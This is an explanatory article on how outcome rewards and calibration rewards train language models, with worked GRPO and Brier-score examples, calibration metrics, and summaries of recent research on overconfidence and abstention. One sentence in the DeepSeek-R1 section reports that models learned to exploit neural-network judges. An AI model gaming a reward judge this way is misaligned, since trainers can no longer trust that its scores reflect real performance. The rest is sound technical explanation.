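# Rewarding correct answers and rewarding calibrated confidence: what each signal teaches a language model

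## What are the two signals, and how does a model learn from a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers of language models use it to improve performance in mathematics, programming and other fields where software can check an answer. Usually, a program checks the model's final answer and gives an *outcome reward* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This raises accuracy, but *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained this way as systematically overconfident. A *calibration reward* is meant to correct this. The model gives a probability that its answer is correct, and the reward depends on how close that probability is to 1 if the answer is right, or to 0 if it is wrong.

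In the basic design, both rewards come from the same right-or-wrong mark, so the calibration reward adds no new information about the answer. It credits the model's confidence in the answer, whereas an outcome reward credits the answer itself.

### One question, four attempts

Suppose a model tries four times to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13. The correct answer is 9. On the first attempt, it notices that the remainders of powers of 7 repeat every twelve steps, works out 9, and states a confidence of 0.9. On the second, it loses track of the calculation and guesses 9, with a confidence of 0.2. On the third, it miscounts the cycle by one step, gets 11, and states a confidence of 0.9. On the fourth, it guesses 3, with a confidence of 0.2.

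The calibration reward can be −(q − a)², where q is the model's confidence and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minus sign makes the reward higher when q is closer to a.

| Attempt | Confidence | Outcome reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and sure | 0.9 | 1 | −0.01 |
| Right by a guess | 0.2 | 1 | −0.64 |
| Wrong and sure | 0.9 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Wrong and doubtful | 0.2 | 0 | −0.04 |

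The outcome reward takes two values across the four attempts, while the calibration reward takes four. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the outcome reward for giving a worked solution and a lucky guess the same reward.

It does this without access to the reasoning. If the model had written 0.9 beside its lucky guess, the guess would have earned −0.01, the same as the worked solution. The guess in the table also scores badly even though low confidence was sensible at the time. Any score based on a single result has this problem.

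### From a mark to a change in the model

The *verifier* is the program or model that produces the mark. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a typical example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, its model had to put the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could check it. For competition programming, the verifier ran the model's code against a set of test cases. In the first version of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the only other reward was for correct formatting. It carried the same weight, and the reasoning could take any form. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges. The name for this kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open language models. Its verification function gives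 a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise.

A *rollout* is one complete attempt at responding to a prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes the model generating tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time until it produces an end-of-text marker. Each batch of rollouts is used for a few training updates and then discarded, and the model generates new ones, so the rewards are always based on roughly the current model's behavior.

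The step from reward to learning is the *policy-gradient update*. "Policy" is the field's word for the model under training, since the model determines what to do next in each situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) boils the update down to a product of two things:

change in parameters ∝ (how good the attempt was) × (the direction that makes its tokens more likely)

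The second factor can be computed with calculus for any text the model can generate. The first is a single number. If it is positive, the update makes the rollout's tokens more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. A larger number in either direction makes the change larger. The same number applies to the whole rollout, which may be thousands of tokens long, and nothing in the product describes what went wrong.

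Using the raw reward as that number works poorly. With rewards of 1 and 0, a right answer to a trivial question gets the same push as a right answer to a question the model almost always fails, and a wrong answer gets no push at all. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for that question. The difference, called the *advantage*, is how much better the rollout did than expected. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the particular attempt reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average.

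An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which has the model attempt each question several times and uses the group's own average as the baseline. If the group's rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

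and every token in the rollout receives that same value. Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects, and some variants leave it out. DeepSeek-R1's training drew 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step, 512 in all.

The four attempts above can serve as a very small group. Under the outcome reward the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so both right answers get an advantage of +1 and both wrong answers get −1. The lucky guess receives as much reinforcement as the worked solution. A calibration reward alone would be no substitute, since a hopeless answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns the maximum. Damani and colleagues add the two, giving a *combined reward* of a − (q − a)². The group now looks like this:

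| Attempt | Advantage, outcome reward | Combined reward | Advantage, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and sure | +1.00 | 0.99 | +1.32 |
| Right by a guess | +1.00 | 0.36 | +0.36 |
| Wrong and sure | −1.00 | −0.81 | −1.43 |
| Wrong and doubtful | −1.00 | −0.04 | −0.25 |

Training still reinforces right answers and suppresses wrong ones, but it now suppresses the confident error more than five times as strongly as the doubtful one. If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question in that step.

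### Where a confidence number can come from

In these examples, q is the model's *stated confidence*, a probability of being correct that it writes out as text. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from two other measures that are often also called confidence.

One measure of a model's confidence is *token probability*. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, and researchers can read the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. Ma and colleagues multiply them over the whole response, while Damani and colleagues average them over the final answer. Both methods measure how likely the text was, which, as Fan and colleagues point out, differs from how likely the answer is to be correct. For example, "9" and "the remainder is 9" make the same claim but have different probabilities. When a model reasons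 before answering, its reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model states it, so the answer's tokens get a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

The other is *agreement between samples*. If a model answers the same question ten times and seven of the answers are 9, the agreement is 0.7. This takes ten times the computation, and a model with a consistent misconception will show high agreement on the wrong answer.

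The categories overlap. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a hybrid that averages over the probabilities of all ten confidence digits instead of taking the one the model happened to write. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts hedging phrases as a further signal, separate from stated percentages. Studies also disagree about which signal is best. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), one earlier comparison favoured stated confidence over token probability, another favoured token probability on less common questions, and a third favoured agreement over stated confidence. The paper itself finds that the ranking can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

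Stated confidence is convenient to train because the number is part of the rollout. A policy-gradient update can act on its tokens just as it acts on the tokens of the answer.

### Measuring whether confidence is any good

Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches the share of answers that are correct. Of the answers a model gives with 0.9 confidence, about nine in ten should be right. To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a model answers twenty questions. On ten of them it states 0.9 and gets six right. On the other ten it states 0.5 and gets five right.

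*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The gap is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.15. Lower is better. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) caution in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* that the result depends on the choice of bins, because a wide bin can let overconfidence in some answers cancel underconfidence in others. Ma and colleagues warn that ECE can also fall simply because accuracy rises, which matters when comparing models before and after training. A model that always states 0.95 improves its ECE from 0.35 to 0.15 when its accuracy goes from 60% to 80%, without learning when to be less confident.

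*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1. The twenty answers contain 11 right and 9 wrong, giving 99 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 30 pairs and the two tie in 49, so the AUROC is (30 + 24.5)/99, or about 0.55.

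The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is again better. A right answer at 0.9 confidence contributes 0.01, a wrong one at 0.9 contributes 0.81, and any answer at 0.5 contributes 0.25. The twenty answers have a Brier score of 0.29. The calibration reward in the four-attempt example is the same squared difference with a minus sign in front.

A model can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. If the model had stated 0.55, its overall accuracy, on all twenty questions, its ECE would be a perfect 0 and its Brier score would improve to about 0.25, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. The opposite case occurs in practice. On a set of questions that require combining several paragraphs, Damani and colleagues found that answer-token probabilities from a model trained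 with RLVR ranked the answers fairly well but were far too high. Their AUROC of 0.72 was the best of all the methods compared, while their ECE of 0.36 was among the worst.

### What a model should have known

Whether a calibration reward penalises errors the model "should have known" about depends on which errors count as foreseeable. A written answer's objective probability of being correct is either 0 or 1, as Damani and colleagues concede in a footnote. Uncertainty comes from a predictor's limited information or computing power. The *success probability*, p, is therefore the chance that an answer is correct given the question and whatever the model has written so far. An error was foreseeable if the risk was visible in that material before anyone checked the answer.

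Damani and colleagues built this kind of visible risk into their data. Each question originally came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs and adjusted the number of irrelevant ones so that the model always received eight. A model that answers without a paragraph it needs is taking a risk it could have noticed. If the paragraph is there but contains a misprint, a wrong answer is just as wrong, but the model could not have seen the risk in the text.

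In decision research, *outcome bias* means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was knowable at the time. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether language models show this bias when they write advice for their own later use. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools, one with a recorded success rate of 80–93% and one with 50–70%. In one condition, a scripted run used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full record, then picked a tool. Averaged over eleven models, the fresh session picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Telling the lesson-writer to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the rate to 7.5%. Some of the effect may be defensible, because a recent failure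 could be a sign of a real fault if the record doesn't state that failures are independent. The effect was much smaller when the record did state this.

A policy-gradient update has the same weakness. It makes a sound attempt less likely if the answer turned out wrong, and a poor attempt more likely if the answer turned out right. A calibration reward has this weakness too, because the mark is also its only evidence of how good the attempt was. Repetition helps, though. Suppose that out of a hundred attempts with the needed paragraph missing, 15 turn out correct. A single mark isn't enough to estimate the risk, but over the hundred attempts the confidence that scores best is 0.15. This is because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is best when stated confidence equals the probability of success. Now suppose that the paragraph is present in another hundred attempts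 and 8 fail because of misprints. Before the check, those 8 look exactly like the other 92, so the best the model can learn is to state 0.92 on all hundred, including the 8 errors.

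## What does a right-or-wrong reward tell the learner, and what does it leave out?

An outcome reward does not depend on whether an error was foreseeable, yet it has become the standard way to train reasoning models. It measures correctness, the actual goal, directly, not through a stand-in such as another model's rating of the answer. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts this as an advantage over learned reward models, whose scores can drift away from what the trainers wanted. The model also does not have to estimate its confidence, so the trainers do not have to decide how heavily to penalize a bad estimate.

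The outcome reward also raises accuracy. When Ma and colleagues trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. However, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that several widely cited gains shrank or vanished when both models in a comparison had the same prompts and number of attempts. They still consider the method effective.

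### Why guessing is never worse

Suppose a model writes its answer first and then its confidence. The stated confidence cannot change whether the answer is right, so the expected right-or-wrong reward is p, the probability that the answer is correct, whether the model writes 0.1 or 0.99.

Updates still make the stated number more likely after a right answer and less likely after a wrong one. But the reward doesn't depend on which number the model states, and raising the probability of one number lowers the rest, so these changes cancel on average. The remaining changes come from noise and from side effects of updates to the reasoning and the answer, which depend on the same parameters. Often the model doesn't state a number during training at all. Ma and colleagues, for example, asked their GRPO model for a confidence only when they tested it.

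A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution, but this matters less over many attempts because guesses are right less often. A method that works nine times in ten averages a reward of 0.9, while guessing among five options averages 0.2, so training favours the method. But if the model can do no better than guess, the reward reinforces guessing.

Abstaining earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. An attempt with probability p of being right earns p on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above 0. Suppose that in a group of four rollouts, one guesses right, one guesses wrong, and two say "I don't know". The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO gives the correct guess an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so it penalizes each "I don't know" as much as the wrong guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes a similar point about benchmarks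 that give no credit for abstaining.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured the effect on unanswerable questions, such as mathematics problems with a necessary fact removed. They trained four models on ordinary competition problems and instructed them to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. Afterwards, the models refused at most 9% of the unanswerable questions in eleven of twelve tests, and 16% in the other. In some cases, refusal rates had fallen by more than 80%.

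Song and colleagues then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and gave "I don't know" a reward of 1 on those. The three larger models refused 70–99% of unanswerable questions, including factual questions unlike anything in the training data. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved on mathematics. Accuracy on answerable questions mostly fell by up to 5 percentage points, but by up to 10 on a set of only 40 questions.

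This is still an outcome reward, with "I don't know" as the right answer to some questions. It teaches a model to notice when a problem is defective, but abstaining on a sound problem that is too hard gets no reward. A model therefore earns the most reward by abstaining only when the chance that the question has no answer exceeds the model's chance of answering it correctly.

A model can also become more accurate and better calibrated while abstaining less. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unattempted, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, left 81. On questions that both attempted, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 34.6% and ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.32. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the extra attempts. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 questions unattempted, and a version trained only to imitate R1's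 reasoning left 76.

### What happens to confidence during training

Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence during GRPO training. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so almost every response ended up with the same high value. Overconfidence, meaning calibration error counted only in bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper's text gives these two figures for AIME24, the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition, but its results table lists them as averages over five benchmarks and shows overconfidence on AIME24 alone rising from 0.431 to 0.505.

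The direction is the same either way, but the levels are less certain. The table gives an accuracy of 42.5% on AIME24. Combined with the curve's average confidence of 0.98, that would mean an ECE of at least 0.55, but the table lists 0.37, so the curve and the table must use different samples or compute confidence differently.

More importantly, this confidence is the probability of the generated text, and the model's *stated* confidence behaved differently. By the same measure, overconfidence in the stated numbers fell from 0.426 to 0.363, and ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372. But accuracy rose by 11 points in the same test, which alone should have lowered ECE by about 11 points. It fell by only about 6, which suggests that stated confidence rose by about 5. The AUROC of stated confidence dropped from 0.61 to 0.53, so by the end it was hardly better than chance at telling right answers from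 wrong ones.

Language models can state high confidence before any reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten responses per question from three models before such training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers showed the same bias towards high values. Fan and colleagues also found that an untrained base model used only a handful of confidence values, and that GRPO did not spread them out.

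### A comparison with supervised fine-tuning

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce labelled answers. They used three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on two kinds of task, answering multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and classifying messages as safe or unsafe. Each training set had 500 examples. They measured confidence as the probability of the *decision token*, the single letter or word that gives the model's choice.

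Averaged over all models and test sets, accuracy was 80.1% before training, 83.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 86.0% after GRPO. Expected calibration error (ECE) at the same stages was 0.18, 0.06 and 0.13. GRPO reduced calibration error, but by less than it raised accuracy, and most confidence values from the GRPO-trained models stayed close to 1.

The supervised models were well calibrated because their training loss, −log(probability given to the correct label), is a proper scoring rule, so supervised fine-tuning in this setting trains confidence directly. The supervised models also answered immediately, whereas the GRPO models reasoned first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Yaldiz and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint by its results on the test set, which tends to make all the scores look better.

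To find out why GRPO left confidence so high, they sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models. In 95–99.9% of the responses, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. They concluded that GRPO had no hesitant rollouts to reinforce. Even if there had been some, an outcome reward would not have singled them out.

They then replaced the model's reasoning on a question with its reasoning from another question, where it had made a different choice. The decision switched to match the substituted reasoning in 92–100% of cases, and the new decision token again had a probability close to 1. The token therefore seems to copy the reasoning's conclusion, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

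Their remedy still trains the reasoning with GRPO but removes GRPO's effect on the decision token, which gets a separate loss. If the decision is right, this loss pulls the token's probability towards 1. If it is wrong, the loss pulls the probabilities of all the options towards equality. The table shows accuracy and ECE, averaged over the three models.

| Test set | Before training | Supervised | GRPO | GRPO with remedy |
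|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0%, 0.23 | 76.3%, 0.07 | 79.8%, 0.19 | 78.4%, 0.13 |
| OpenBookQA (not trained on) | 86.3%, 0.12 | 86.9%, 0.05 | 91.1%, 0.08 | 92.5%, 0.03 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.4%, 0.19 | 86.5%, 0.04 | 88.5%, 0.11 | 88.9%, 0.08 |
| XSTest (not trained on) | 79.8%, 0.19 | 83.0%, 0.09 | 84.6%, 0.15 | 85.4%, 0.10 |

The remedy had a lower ECE than plain GRPO in all twelve combinations of model and test set. The largest reduction was 8.4 percentage points, for the smallest model on CommonsenseQA. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.7 points of accuracy on that test set. Supervised fine-tuning still had a lower ECE than the remedy in nine of the twelve combinations.

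The remedy builds in some overconfidence. With K options and a success probability of p, the new loss is lowest when the decision token's probability is p + (1 − p)/K. For a safe-or-unsafe decision that is right 70% of the time, this is 0.85. Yaldiz and colleagues accept a floor of 1/K on this probability so that the final decision continues to match the reasoning. Isotonic regression takes less compute and did better on the moderation data. It remaps a finished model's confidence values using answers with known results, and it reduced plain GRPO's ECE to 0.04–0.05, compared with 0.07–0.09 for the remedy alone.

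These results cover one family of fairly small models and decisions that fit into a single token.

### Does the reward force a model onto one solution?

Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for rising confidence. They state that without a term that encourages variety, any policy that maximises expected accuracy puts all its probability on a single response. If this were true, the outcome reward alone would produce extreme confidence.

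Expected accuracy is the total probability of all correct responses, so the claim isn't true as stated. If a question has three correct solutions, a model that always writes the first scores 1, and so does a model that writes each of them a third of the time. Ma and colleagues' proof relies on a theorem that at least one optimal distribution puts all the probability on a single response. Other optimal distributions can spread it over several, and in an appendix they concede that any distribution over correct responses achieves the same value. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves this directly, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) reaches the same result.

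The corrected argument shows that an outcome reward *allows* a model to concentrate on one solution. Whether the model does so depends on how training proceeds. Lochab and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Suppose one correct solution has a probability of 0.4 and another 0.1. In a group of 16 rollouts, the first appears 6.4 times on average and the second 1.6 times. Each appearance receives the same advantage, so the first solution gets about four times as much total reinforcement and appears even more often in the next group. A solution with a probability well below 1 in 16 will usually not appear.

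In a toy model with three correct outputs, almost all the probability ended up on the one that was most likely at the start. When the outputs started out equally likely, the one that ended up with most of the probability was random. The loop stops once every rollout is correct, because the advantages are then all zero.

Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model can preserve the relative probabilities of correct answers, at least in theory. Dymetman shows that as the weight of this penalty approaches zero, the ideal result is the original model restricted to correct answers. For example, three correct outputs with original probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 would end up at 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Real networks may not be able to represent that distribution exactly. A small penalty can then favour a model that is right 98% of the time and nearly always gives the same answer over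 one that is right 93% of the time and keeps the original variety. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Yaldiz and colleagues used such a penalty.

A model that puts all its probability on one correct response to a question is not overconfident on that question, because a confidence of 1 is accurate. Overconfidence appears only if this concentration carries over to questions the model gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that it does, because a small change to a question can make the old answer wrong while hardly changing the model's probabilities. This is plausible and fits their measurements, but it is a claim about generalisation that doesn't follow from what maximises the reward.

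### Indifference and active pressure

The outcome reward does not depend on the confidence a model states, so a model that habitually writes 0.95 gains nothing by stopping or by going up to 0.99. The probability of an answer token does affect the average reward, because it is also how often the model chooses that answer.

Suppose a set of messages look alike to the model, and 70% of them are safe. A calibrated model would give "Safe" a probability of 0.7. If it samples its answers at that rate, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, whereas always answering "Safe" is right 70% of the time. The outcome reward therefore pushes the probability towards 1, well above the calibrated 0.7. Yaldiz and colleagues argue similarly in an appendix, predicting that RLVR would make even a well-calibrated model overconfident, but they have not tested this.

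The training algorithm can make a model overconfident even when the reward favours calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule. In a simulation, GRPO drove the predictions to 0.01 or 0.99, the most extreme values available, and the ECE was 0.24. With PPO, and with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the ECE stayed below 0.01. When they trained Qwen3-4B on results from real gene-editing experiments, the ECE was 0.29 with standard GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other methods.

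Dividing by the standard deviation causes the problem. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and two rollouts predict 0.65 and 0.75. The higher prediction earns 0.14 more if the event happens and 0.34 less if it doesn't. Weighted by how often each case occurs, both differences are about 0.10, so they cancel. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size before this weighting, so the more frequent case outweighs the other and the predictions keep rising. In this setup, all rollouts in a group share one outcome, whereas a model judging its own answers may have both right and wrong ones in a group.

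Before verifiers became common, the reward itself also pushed language models directly toward stating high confidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a model that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to identical responses, either 7–10 or 0–3 out of 10. The reward models they tested clearly tended to rate the versions with high confidence scores above those with low ones, whether the response was good or bad.

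The effect on trained models depended on whether the responses graded by the reward model included confidence scores. After ordinary training, the ECE of a Llama 3 model that answered without reasoning fell on four of six test sets. When some of the training prompts included a request for a confidence score, ECE rose on five of the six. Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward model to score bad responses higher when they stated low confidence, and ECE fell below its starting value on all six.

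A verifier that checks only the final answer cannot have this bias. Later findings on models trained with verifiers are mixed. Damani and colleagues found that RLVR substantially worsened calibration on kinds of task outside the training data, but *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models stated better-calibrated confidence than ordinary models, which answer without long reasoning. The paper attributes the gain to slow, exploratory reasoning, because ordinary models also improved when their prompts included three examples of such reasoning. A reasoning model may therefore state its confidence better than an ordinary one even if the outcome reward did not teach it to.

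## How can a reward show a model that it should have doubted an answer?

Trainers can encourage a model to state its confidence honestly by scoring that confidence, but the most obvious scoring rule fails. It penalizes the model by the absolute difference between its stated confidence q and the mark a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time. If it states 0.7, the penalty is 0.3 on right answers and 0.7 on wrong ones, an average of 0.42. If it states 1, the penalty is 0 on right answers and 1 on wrong ones, an average of 0.30. The rule therefore favors claiming certainty, even though 30% of the answers are wrong.

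### Scores that reward an honest probability

Squaring the difference solves this problem. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average squared difference is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. With p = 0.7, the average penalty is now 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1. This penalty, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

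The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, and it is also *strictly proper*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this to mean that forecasters expect a worse score if they state anything other than what they believe. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), proper scoring rules became an established way to assess forecasts in the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

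The other common example is the *logarithmic score*, which is log q if the answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. Its expected value is also highest at q = p, but it penalizes extreme errors much more heavily. A wrong answer given with confidence 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.3 under the logarithmic score. At 0.999, the penalties are 0.998 and 6.9. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

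Some recent calibration rewards for language models are not proper. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) names two, including the one that Ma and colleagues use. Their reward is based on the plain difference between the model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. How much this distorts confidence depends on the smoothing. If the smoothed accuracy barely varies between attempts at the same question, the model scores best by stating a confidence close to its average accuracy. With unsmoothed right-or-wrong marks, it scores best by stating 0 or 1.

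### The combined reward

Damani and colleagues call training on their combined reward, a − (q − a)², RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Since a is either 0 or 1, the reward simplifies to

2qa − q²

When a model states confidence q in its answer, a right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². Later methods build on this reward, including *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence a model states about its reasoning.

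*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at the same formula by averaging over different tolerances for risk. The process is like a series of bets, one for each threshold t between 0 and 1. The model takes a bet if its confidence is above t, winning 1 − t if the answer is right and losing t if it is wrong. At t = 0.9, it can win 0.1 or lose 0.9, so the bet is worth taking only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. Averaging the results over all thresholds and doubling the average gives 2qa − q². The model scores lower on average if it overstates its confidence, because it accepts bad bets, or understates it, because it turns down good ones.

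The table shows what happens when the answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

The expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term penalizes the model when its stated confidence, q, differs from its probability of being correct, p. The penalty is small for small errors, since being off by 0.1 lowers the expected reward by 0.01, while being off by 0.3 lowers it by 0.09. The first term grows with p, so a model that reports its confidence accurately earns more if its answers are more likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule preserves this incentive, and under some, a model can earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

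### One mark, two uses

The combined reward needs no more checking than the outcome reward. In the formula 2qa − q², the model supplies q, so only the mark a has to be checked.

The calibration reward therefore adds no fact about the world. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia with a confidence of 0.9, the outcome reward of 0 shows that the answer is wrong. The calibration reward of −0.81 shows the same thing, and neither reward indicates that the correct answer is Canberra.

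Different confidence numbers now earn different rewards. Suppose a model sometimes writes 0.8 and sometimes 0.9 beside answers of a certain kind. Writing 0.9 earns 0.03 more than writing 0.8 when the answer is right and 0.17 less when it is wrong. Over ten such answers, writing 0.9 each time earns 0.10 more in total than writing 0.8 if nine are right, and 0.10 less if eight are right. Under the outcome reward, both numbers would earn the same total in either case.

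One confident error does not prove that a model was overconfident, because answers given at 0.9 confidence should be wrong one time in ten. In a batch of ten independent answers at that confidence, a perfectly calibrated model would get two or more wrong about 26% of the time. The reward still favours lower confidence after every error, whether or not the original confidence was sensible, and only correct answers to similar questions can offset this. The reward can therefore teach a model that it should have doubted an answer only across many cases.

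The reward adjusts a model's confidence across cases that the model treats alike. Suppose a model recalls capital cities accurately and the dates of minor treaties badly, but nothing in its processing distinguishes a firm memory from a vague one. Errors about treaties will then lower its confidence about capitals too. It can state different probabilities for the two only if it has some information that distinguishes them when it writes the number.

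In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) define the target as the likelihood of being correct given the model's internal knowledge, which they note nobody can observe directly. To train a model to copy this likelihood, researchers would first have to estimate it, for example from repeated attempts, and the model would also learn the errors in the estimate. A proper scoring rule avoids this step because it needs only a mark of right or wrong for each answer.

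A model can also be trained on such a rule without reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that choose from a fixed list of options and give each a probability. When the right option is known, training directly on the score leads to the same optimum as reinforcement learning, with less random variation. A model that writes out its reasoning is harder to train this way, because its answer can be checked only after it has made the attempt. Reinforcement learning can also change the reasoning that leads to the confidence number.

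### Calibrated but uninformative

As the twenty-question example showed, a model that states its average accuracy for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader choose which answers to check. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) used the phrase "well-calibrated but clearly useless" for a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the same warning about language models.

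The Brier score does register the difference. Suppose half the questions are easy for a model, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Stating the overall accuracy of 0.6 throughout gives 0.24, while stating 0.9 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones gives 0.15. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

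The calculation first groups answers by stated confidence. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is high when different confidence values correspond to different chances of being right. *Uncertainty* is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, so it does not depend on the stated confidence.

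Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a more intuitive reading of reliability and resolution, based on replacing each stated confidence with the actual accuracy of its group. Reliability is how much this correction would improve the Brier score. Resolution is how much better the corrected numbers would score than stating the overall accuracy every time. The table applies this to four models that give the same answers to the easy and hard questions above, so uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row.

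| Confidence on easy / hard questions | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 1 / 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 / 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 |

The model in the third row is too confident on both kinds of question, and its ECE is much worse than the second-row model's. But its Brier score is better because it reports higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones.

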